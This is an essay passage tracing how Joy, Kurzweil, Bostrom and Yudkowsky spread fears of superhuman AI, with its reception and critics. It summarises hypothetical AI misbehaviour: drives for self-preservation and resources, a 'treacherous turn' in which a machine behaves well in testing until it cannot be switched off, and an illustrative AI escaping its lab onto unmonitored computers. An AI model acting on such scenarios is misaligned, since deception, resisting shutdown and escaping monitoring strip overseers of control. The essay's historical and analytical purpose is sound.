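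Joy and Kurzweil met in the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Joy was sitting with John Searle, a philosopher who studied consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument that he and Searle had begun on stage. Kurzweil said that technology would accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction, but he took it more seriously from an inventor he respected.

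Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published. It described a utopia in which people come close to immortality by merging with machines, and Joy felt sure Kurzweil "had to be understating the dangers". The passage that troubled him most describes a possible future in which machines do everything better than people. People let them make more and more decisions, because the results are better, until society is too complex for people to run. Nobody hands over power and no machine seizes it, but "turning them off would amount to suicide". In the passage's other scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else.

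The reader learns only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy took to handing the book to friends and watching their faces as they turned the page. Oddly, Kurzweil's optimistic bestseller had used a terrorist's writing to give a clear account of how humanity might permanently lose control to machines.

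Joy's fears went well beyond AI. He argued that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike earlier weapons, can copy themselves. These technologies also need no rare materials or large factories, so a small group with the right knowledge could do what had once taken a state. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought might be enough for an intelligent robot. From there he saw only a small step to robots that built improved copies of themselves and replaced us.

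Joy's essay also discusses Drexler, in a way that supports the case for Kurzweil. Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, and it had given him "a sense of calm". He reread it more than ten years later, after learning from the physicist Brosl Hasslacher that molecular-scale electronics had become practical, and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers. Hasslacher therefore deserves some credit for the nanotechnology part of Joy's alarm. At about this time Joy also found a book by Moravec that envisaged robots squeezing humans out of existence, so he might have arrived at the same fear without Kurzweil, but his own account leaves little doubt that Kurzweil started it.

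He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons and the international treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He wanted inspections to verify compliance, an oath for scientists and engineers like the one doctors take, and whistleblowers willing to speak up even if they suffered for it. He admitted that inspection would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because companies were developing these technologies for commercial use.

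### The reaction

Newspapers covered Joy's essay before the magazine was on sale. In *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, a report in the Washington Post, Garreau (2000) reported Joy's comparison of his warning with Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and quoted the internet pioneer Stewart Brand, who called Joy "the adult in the room". The next day Markoff (2000) wrote in the New York Times that such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, and named *The Age of Spiritual Machines* among the recent books that had raised the possibility of superintelligent machines. Journalists were still writing about the essay in October, when Dixon (2000) described it in *Manifest Technology* as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work.

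Many technologists were unimpressed by Joy's essay. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, probably because change frightened them. Reason's *Joy, to the World* called the essay "a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto", and Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) accused Joy of not having read the people who had already thought about these problems.

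Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, objected that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial, and that they leave out society. In the 1950s people predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, regulators, treaties and accidents then slowed the industry drastically. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's graphs as well as to Joy's fears. Their technical reassurance has held up less well. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's common sense or command of language, and that robots could not learn in any significant way. They were still grateful to Joy for warning of possible trouble.

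Kurzweil's own response was friendlier than most. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, said that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies and had "played a role in bringing these dangers to Bill's attention". He put the fuss down to Joy's standing in the industry, and compared it to the attention the financier George Soros got for mildly criticising capitalism. The two men often appeared together as optimist and pessimist, but Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy on whether the dangers were technically possible. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, and said that the world would get through it in 25. (Doubling the rate once a decade actually gives about thirty.)

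Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about the remedy. He argued that abandoning whole fields would mean giving up cures for cancer and would drive research underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on it. He preferred to give up narrower things, such as machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, which guidelines from Drexler's Foresight Institute already ruled out. For the rest, he relied on regulation and on defences that improve along with the threats, as antivirus software had. His tone was more urgent by 2003, when he said in CIO's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* that "this is a race, and there is no alternative."

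### Hope or catastrophe?

Kurzweil arguably popularised hope. *Time* promised immortality on its cover, and his publisher still quotes a newspaper's praise for his vision of "a breathtakingly better world". Somebody who believed everything he wrote would want to build superhuman AI sooner, with good defences. If some of his readers acted on that, he may have influenced the danger itself more than anyone's fear of it.

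His defenders can reply that people must expect such machines before they can fear them. Joy, for example, had watched *Star Trek* since childhood, and he asks in the essay why its half-robotic villains, the Borg, had never worried him. He seems to have thought of intelligent robots as fiction. He became afraid when Kurzweil convinced him that they might be thirty years off.

But the same expectation left other people cheerful. When Joy shared his worries with the computer scientist Danny Hillis, Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil's book quotes Hillis as saying that he would happily take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Hillis took the forecast as seriously as Joy did, but it didn't frighten him. Joy's reasons for thinking the machines would harm people came largely from Kaczynski and Moravec. Kurzweil deserves credit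 for a premise that the fear of AI depends on, but he shares the credit for that fear with everyone who supplied the rest of the argument.

Kurzweil might have done more to popularise the idea of catastrophe himself. Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Taken literally, that allows for a risk of disaster of nearly one in two, but magazines gave more prominence to 2045, his predicted date for the singularity.

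His fame also put some people off. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* recalled dismissing the singularity after finding an encyclopedia article full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, while still believing that AI was achievable. The review raises the suspicion that he cherry-picked his examples. Even in 2024, with chatbots in everyday use, Publishers Weekly's review of his new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, called it a "fanciful prognosis".

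## The case for Bostrom: making the danger respectable

Kurzweil found a large readership for superhuman AI, but his fame did little to make the subject respectable in universities. In Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a New Yorker profile, Bostrom said that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the field, and that academics stayed away to avoid being taken for cranks too. The case for putting Bostrom first is that his *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2014, made it safer for academics to take part.

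Bostrom had spent years among the supposed cranks himself. As a graduate student in 1996 he joined the Extropians, an online group who hoped that technology would abolish ageing and death, and he soon co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. He had also published the core of the book's argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, so its designers had to give it human-friendly motivations. In Khatchadourian's view, Bostrom brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas in 2014, and was not aiming for deep originality.

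### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom begins the book with a fable about some sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the chick to help them build nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, wants to work out how to tame an owl first, but the others think that finding an egg will be hard enough. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

The argument itself starts from the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals and which Drexler later used for his own purposes. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, and that skill doesn't determine which goals to have. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book, gives the example of an agent as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such an agent would be very odd, but the idea isn't contradictory. We therefore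 can't rely on a very intelligent machine to notice that its goal is silly and pick a better one.

Next comes instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists several things that would help an agent with almost any goal:

- staying in existence
- keeping its present goals
- improving its own thinking
- improving its technology
- acquiring resources

The grass-counter would stop counting if somebody switched it off or gave it a different goal. With more computers and sensors, it could check its total repeatedly. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose job is to increase a factory's output of paperclips. In the version quoted in Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), the machine turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It isn't hostile to people, but they live on material it can use.

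Giving a machine a kinder goal might not make it safe. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, pointed out that a machine told to keep people safe and happy could seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom also considers an "oracle" that only answers questions, but he told Khatchadourian that it might contain agent-like processes, which could start acting on the world to find the answer.

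This would be less alarming if engineers could watch the machine misbehave, switch it off and try again. Bostrom doubts that they could, because he thinks AI might improve quickly once it nears human intelligence. Following Yudkowsky, he suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which looks huge to us, is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. The two human brains are almost identical. AI might therefore take decades to get from a mouse's intelligence to a chimpanzee's and then to the village idiot's, but pass Einstein soon afterwards, without much warning.

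He puts the speed into a formula:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system itself supplies most of it.

Suppose that, from then on, a system twice as intelligent puts in twice as much effective effort, while recalcitrance stays the same. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. But if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out and intelligence rises at a constant rate. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes, which nobody had measured.

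If the take-off is fast, the leading project might get so far ahead that its AI could impose its goals on the whole world. A machine with a bad goal would also have a reason to behave well during testing, while people could still switch it off. Bostrom calls its later change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". The makers would discover their mistake only when they could no longer correct it, so they have to solve the control problem before they build the machine.

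Brundage admired the book, but he reported three doubts about this last part:

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks. There is no single place to improve it, so one project could not vastly outpace the rest of the world.
- The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds up its progress.
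- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI might run into a wall of growing complexity. He thought that the same wall might explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

All three doubts concern the speed of the take-off. If the doubts are right, people would probably get several attempts at controlling advanced AI, but they would still have to worry about its goals. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, told Ough that AI now seems to be heading towards many systems rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over, though he allowed that this could change. Bostrom himself wrote that many of the points in his book were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which.

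### How the book spread

The first newspaper reviewers recommended *Superintelligence*, though some found it hard to read. The Financial Times complained of opaque language but accepted the case for starting work on the values of machines. The Economist thought the subject deserved hard thinking even if the prospect seemed remote. The Daily Telegraph called the book "a hard read" in its headline.

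It nevertheless came 17th on the New York Times list of bestselling science books for August 2014. Bostrom calls it a "surprise New York Times bestseller" in the publicity for his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. The claim deserves the same caution as those about Kurzweil's books, because 17th place on a monthly science list could mean fairly modest sales.

That August, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". British and American news organisations reported the tweet within days.

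In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published a two-part essay about AI on his site, *Wait But Why*, with stick-figure drawings and jokes. It popularised Bostrom's ideas as Mansfield's magazine column had popularised Drexler's, but more faithfully. Urban took much of the first part from Kurzweil, including the argument about accelerating progress. In the second part he compared Kurzweil's hopes with Bostrom's fears and explained how a machine with a harmless goal might kill people. He adapted the paperclip machine into a story about an AI called Turry, whose job is to practise writing a company's thank-you notes by hand. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and goes on writing notes. Readers with no background in philosophy could follow the essay, and Musk recommended it too.

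The endorsements continued through the spring. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and would co-found OpenAI that December, wrote that *Superintelligence* was "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. In March, Gates highly recommended the book to an audience in China and asked how people could fail to see what a huge challenge AI was. The same month, Bostrom gave a TED talk that covered the main steps of his argument in about 15 minutes.

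Bostrom also had support from AI researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed, advertised the book with a line from Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher who thought every intelligent person should read it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, became one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters. Russell told Khatchadourian that, as far as he knew, nobody had shown that the problems Bostrom described were not real.

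Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies in October 2015, and Khatchadourian's profile appeared in November. By then Bostrom was travelling abroad to speak nearly every month, and his audiences had included Google and a presidential commission in Washington. Khatchadourian reported that Bostrom's supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides, which helped start the environmental movement.

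The figures for Bostrom's reach are incomplete. According to his own publicity, his writings have been translated into more than 30 languages and he is one of the world's most-cited philosophers, but it gives no sales figure for *Superintelligence*. Other people's descriptions of his influence are flattering but vague. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, says in his newsletter *Import AI 445* that Bostrom introduced "many people" to superintelligence and AI risk. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, credits him with bringing superintelligence into the public psyche. Bostrom told Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that people occasionally recognised him in the street.

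### The reaction of AI researchers

Many of the people who built AI disliked the book. David Krueger (2026) gives an inside account in *Diary of a Doomer*. Krueger, now a professor of machine learning in Montreal, began a master's degree there in 2013, in one of the world's leading deep learning groups. He had gone into the field largely because he feared that AI would cause human extinction. He thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have thought about it. He found that most had not really thought about it. Once, over drinks, a fellow student asked what would happen after people built superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would eat the Earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

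Krueger remembers *Superintelligence* as "a big hit", despite being "bone-dry", and says it annoyed virtually all AI researchers, who took it for ignorant speculation. Bengio, then one of his supervisors, said that people had read too much science fiction, and went on the radio in Canada to play down the danger. When Bengio posted the broadcast to the group's mailing list, Krueger objected. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

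Krueger thinks the book started a valuable discussion that would otherwise not have happened for a long time. He says researchers were happy to ignore the subject and took it up only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. This is an odd kind of success for a book credited with making the danger respectable, since its popularity came first and forced the experts to argue about it. Krueger is recalling a single laboratory more than ten years later, but the email thread is good evidence that the argument took place. Bengio later became a prominent advocate for reducing the risk.

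Some of the critics in Khatchadourian's profile thought that human-level AI was too far off. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, said it was "eons away", and Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Speaking seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he agreed that researchers would one day have to face Bostrom's questions, but said that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years.

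The technologist Jaron Lanier objected instead that people were really talking about religion, with an end-of-days story to help them cope with being human. That may explain why some readers found the book appealing, but it doesn't show that any step of the argument is false.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, told Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in 2015 that he expected AI no sooner than 2070, and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

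Brundage, who later worked at Bostrom's institute, thought that many critics had missed the point by repeatedly writing that present-day AI was weak, which Bostrom knew. Bostrom argued that making a highly intelligent system safe might take decades, so people should start early even if the system itself was decades away. But Brundage found the last chapters thin. Bostrom wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and he wanted AI companies to cooperate, but he offered little on which technologies to choose or how to get competing companies to invest in one another.

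Two meetings show how far opinion moved. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of their work. Most were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, who helped organise the discussions, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark brought researchers together with Bostrom and others in Puerto Rico. Somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights, but many prominent researchers signed the open letter calling for more work on making AI robust and beneficial.

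*Superintelligence* came out between the two meetings, but deep learning also took off in that period. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all his contemporaries were seeing progress they had not expected. The book and the progress probably both helped, and we can't tell from comparing the meetings how much each contributed. The comparison also overstates the change, since a call for beneficial AI is easy to sign. Researchers still risked their reputations by talking about extinction. Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that people feared for their careers if they raised it.

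### The part that famous endorsers played

Bostrom wrote the book, but perhaps it was Musk who told the public about the danger. CBS News's headline on 4 August 2014 was about Musk's tweet and did not name Bostrom. Ten years later, when Oxford closed Bostrom's institute, the Guardian called him an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in its headline. The headline writers evidently assumed readers would know Musk's name and might not know Bostrom's.

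Bostrom's defenders can reply that Musk, Gates and Altman were all recommending his book. Musk's tweet compared AI with nuclear weapons without giving a reason, but readers who wanted one could find it in Bostrom's book or in a retelling such as Urban's. Bostrom does seem to have supplied much of the warning's content, though much of its reach came from Musk's fame.

It is harder to show that Bostrom changed the endorsers' minds. People often recommend a book because they already agree with it. Altman's praise implies he had seen other things on the subject. Russell spoke about the danger on a conference panel in 2013 and put his name to Hawking's article three months before the book came out. General readers could already find a warning in *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the journalist James Barrat.

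These people might well have gone on worrying without *Superintelligence*, but they would have had less to cite. Brundage describes earlier writing on the subject as mostly conference papers, wide-ranging collections and journalistic books, and thinks Bostrom's book was clearly more rigorous and complete than any of it. An executive who says that machines may kill everyone is less likely to be ridiculed if they can cite an Oxford professor's book, so the book made a real contribution even if the executive already believed in the danger.

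Bostrom may also have encouraged some people to build the technology he was warning about. Ough suggests that Altman and other chief executives might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Readers convinced by *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligent machine could determine the future might conclude that they should build it themselves.

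### Bostrom after *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's respectability suffered in January 2023. He learned that Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, was about to publish an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology that called it disgusting, but some of his staff disapproved of the apology, and critics took the affair as evidence that longtermism was rooted in eugenics. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. The university closed his institute in April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said the email had nothing to do with that decision.

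He had meanwhile been writing *Deep Utopia*, which came out in 2024. The book is about what people would do, and what would give their lives meaning, if superintelligence went well and nobody's work was needed any more. Some observers thought he had become an optimist. He told Ough there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. In 2014 it had seemed more urgent to describe the risks, and now he wanted to fill in the other part of the map. (He had told the Royal Society in 2015 that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity.)

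He then turned to how, and how soon, people should build superintelligence. In a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he proposed that companies with shareholders from all over the world should develop human-level AI under rules set by governments. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considered whether to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since 170,000 people already die every day. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for someone with a fatal illness.

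Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, building superintelligence now or never building it. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

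Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay in this model is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or require a totalitarian state to enforce it.

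All these calculations count only people alive now. At the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took an impersonal point of view, which also counts future generations, and named reducing existential risk as our principal moral priority. Extinction is a far greater loss from that point of view, and he acknowledges in the 2026 paper that even very long delays could be worth it. He had planned to analyse that case too, but says in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set it aside for future work, "which might never get done". He also stresses that other important factors would affect the best timing.

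Those qualifications did not satisfy Häggström. In *Full speed ahead*, he counts Bostrom among the people who have influenced him most, but reads the paper as a case for speeding AI up, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The press liked the prospect of longer lives. That November, IBTimes UK promised readers lives of up to 1,400 years in the headline of *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), much as *Time* had once promised them immortality in its coverage of Kurzweil.

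## The case for Yudkowsky: from a small readership to a bestseller

Unlike Bostrom, who wrote as an Oxford professor, Yudkowsky had no professorship, and for most of his career he published his writing free online. The case for putting him first rests on two periods. Before 2023 he reached relatively few people, but some of them read hundreds of thousands of his words and went to work on the problem he described. Since 2023 he has sought a general audience through a magazine article, a TED talk, podcasts and a bestselling book.

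### The Sequences

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays for the blog Overcoming Bias and then for LessWrong. Readers call them the Sequences, because he arranged many of them in series that build on one another. In 2015 MIRI published more than 300 of them as an e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

Most of the essays are about reasoning rather than AI. For example, Yudkowsky discussed how much a piece of evidence should change your mind, and how to notice that you are defending a belief only because it is yours. He thought people made basic mistakes when they reasoned about AI, so he tried to teach them to think more clearly first.

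Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" shows how the lessons led to AI. He imagined creatures who care only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The correct sizes are prime numbers, but the creatures have never worked this out. Some of them see no need to fear a very clever machine because they assume it would build correct heaps. But the machine could work out which heaps they like and still not care about heaps. Yudkowsky thought that people who expect a superintelligence to be too wise to harm them are making the same mistake.

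In other essays he used evolution to argue that a process can select very hard for one thing and still produce a mind that wants something else. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he argued that a machine with nearly all our values could still ruin the future. If it lacked only our dislike of boredom, it might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

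Readers who had accepted these points one at a time, in essays that seemed to be about logic or biology, had granted much of the argument about AI before they reached its conclusion. This is good teaching, though a sceptic might call it getting people to agree before they know what they are agreeing to. People who disliked Yudkowsky's style would also have given up long before the three-hundredth essay, so those who finished probably agreed with him more than an average reader would have.

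Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of those readers, so the best evidence of their importance is what people in the field say. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book for the magazine Asterisk, calls him "inarguably the founder of the field" of AI safety. She thinks most people who work in it probably chose to because of him, in one way or another. She gives no figures, but she is a rationalist who knows the field, and the rest of her review is too harsh for this to be flattery.

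Some of his opponents agree about his standing. The founders of Mechanize, a company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world, complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument for them to answer. In an essay that a LessWrong reader reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, they wrote that the community did have "a central figure", Yudkowsky.

### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

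Yudkowsky's most popular early work was a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published in instalments on a fan fiction site from February 2010 to March 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words.

In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, who brings the boy up on science. At Hogwarts, Harry starts doing experiments. His schoolmate Draco Malfoy believes that wizards are losing their power because they marry outside their own kind. Harry gets Draco to help him test the theory rather than calling him a bigot. They work out what they should expect to see if it is true and if it is false, and then they look. The evidence goes against Draco, who is miserable about it. Readers of the Sequences learn the same lesson, but here it comes with a friendship and a plot.

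The story hardly mentions AI, but Yudkowsky's worries about it are easy to see in the plot. Near the end, Voldemort learns from prophecies that Harry endangers the world, and makes him swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it. Voldemort then orders his followers to kill Harry, who looks helpless. Yudkowsky gave his readers sixty hours to find Harry a way out, and said the ending would be sadder if they failed. Harry escapes by using magic in a way his captors hadn't foreseen. The episode suggests two of Yudkowsky's beliefs about superintelligence, that people must restrain a dangerous mind before it acts and that they can't list everything a cleverer prisoner might try.

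The novel led readers to the argument about AI indirectly. Yudkowsky wrote it to promote the rationalist community and the skills he taught on LessWrong, and he used it to ask for donations to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs courses in those skills. A reader who enjoyed Harry's reasoning could go on to the essays, and from there to AI. The economist James Miller, an acquaintance who had given money to Yudkowsky's institute, called the novel an "excellent marketing strategy" in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*. Miller agreed with Yudkowsky, but thought it "profoundly arrogant" of him to assume that more rational people would come to agree as well.

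Volunteers have translated the novel into at least fourteen languages, and the best figures for its readership come from Russia. In 2018 a fan, Mikhail Samin, set out to print 1,000 copies of the Russian translation and raised the money within 30 hours. By the end of the campaign, 7,278 people had given 11.4 million roubles, or about $175,000, and Samin printed 21,000 copies. He sent some to libraries and others to schools as prizes for academic olympiad winners.

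The backers paid about $24 each on average for a book they could read free online, which suggests unusual devotion. Copies of the novel given as olympiad prizes also reached clever teenagers, some of whom would be old enough to work in AI a few years later. But these figures measure interest in a story about Harry Potter, and we can't tell from them how many of its readers went on to worry about AI.

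### 2023: an article, a talk and podcasts

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, far more people wanted to know where AI was heading, and Yudkowsky began to accept invitations. In February 2023 he told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that he expected AI to kill everyone, and they were visibly shaken.

The following month, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. He explained why in *Time* on 29 March, writing that if people built a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He also wrote that countries should be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre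 with an airstrike, even if this risked a nuclear war.

This follows from his premises, since some people would probably survive a nuclear war and he believes that nobody would survive a superintelligence. But it led to bad headlines, such as Vice's "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI".

The day after the article appeared, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about its prediction at a briefing, and people in the room laughed. Yudkowsky had been making the argument behind the prediction to blog readers for over fifteen years. In April he gave a short TED talk in Vancouver and predicted that people would end up facing something smarter than they were that did not want what they wanted. That September, *Time* included him in its list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

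The *Time* article clearly reached many people. It is probably weaker evidence that Yudkowsky caused the public debate, because ChatGPT and the open letter both came first, and the article was a response to the letter. Public interest in extinction also proved fragile. In a 2026 episode, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the podcasters recall that people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world.

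### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to restart that conversation. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025), a post announcing their book, Soares wrote that many people were alarmed about AI but afraid of sounding alarmist. He hoped a blunt book would make it easier for them to say so. The book is about 60,000 words long, less than a tenth the length of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

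Near the start of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They add that they are not exaggerating for effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and can find and correct a faulty line. A modern AI system consists mainly of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, which a training process adjusts repeatedly until the system performs better. Nobody knows what most of the numbers do, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as grown rather than crafted. If a chatbot threatens a journalist, its makers can't look up the number responsible and change it.

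Training also favours systems that pursue goals, because a system that keeps looking for ways round an obstacle will succeed at more tasks than one that stops. But the engineers can't choose the goal directly. They can only reward good results, and a system might produce those in training while pursuing a quite different goal. The authors again use evolution as an example. People evolved a taste for sugar because it contains energy, and then invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

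A superintelligence with a strange goal would have little reason to keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a world full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to achieve "strange alien purposes", just as people don't happen to keep a prime number of stones in their homes. The 2008 essay also used prime numbers. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, the superintelligence would have other uses for the resources people need to live, and it might also kill people because they could get in its way.

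The authors don't claim to know how it would do this. The book includes a story about an AI that escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unmonitored computers, and eventually releases a virus, but they offer it only as an illustration. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares explained his confidence on a podcast by comparing it to watching somebody play chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He would be sure of the result without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate.

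People could not learn from the mistake either, because it would kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a spacecraft, which engineers have to get right before it is out of their reach. They want governments to stop the work everywhere. Their proposal would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies were using tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model when the book came out.

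### The argument about speed

Collier's most serious objection is to the claim that people get only one try. She thinks the claim depends on a fast take-off, as Bostrom's version did, since gradual progress would let engineers catch weaker systems misbehaving first. Yet the authors give fast take-off only two sentences in the introduction and hardly defend it. After reading an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast take-off, but she didn't believe him.

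*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a free introduction that MIRI published separately from the book, contains some of the missing defence. Its best example is the board game Go, where computer programs went within a year from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the strongest.

Go may be a poor guide, since it has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself. Collier points out that language models have improved fairly predictably. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but AI had already spent years between the two when Collier wrote. That counts against his forecast, although a few years is not very long if researchers need decades to make AI safe, as Bostrom thought they might.

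She also finds it suspicious that Yudkowsky's conclusion has never changed. In the 2000s he expected programmers to build AI by hand, and for years he doubted that neural networks would amount to much, which he has since admitted was a mistake. He argued then that hand-built AI would end up with alien values because its values would warp as it improved itself. Now he argues that AI will have alien values because companies grow it. He could be right both times, since different methods can lead to the same danger. But if the danger doesn't depend on how people make AI, it is odd to spend a chapter on the method.

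Collier called the book a "regression" and advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old essays. The authors wrote the book for people who won't read those essays, including most of the general public.

### Reception and sales

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. It reached 7th place on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and 8th on the hardcover nonfiction list. The New Yorker and the Guardian both chose it as one of the best books of 2025, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books.

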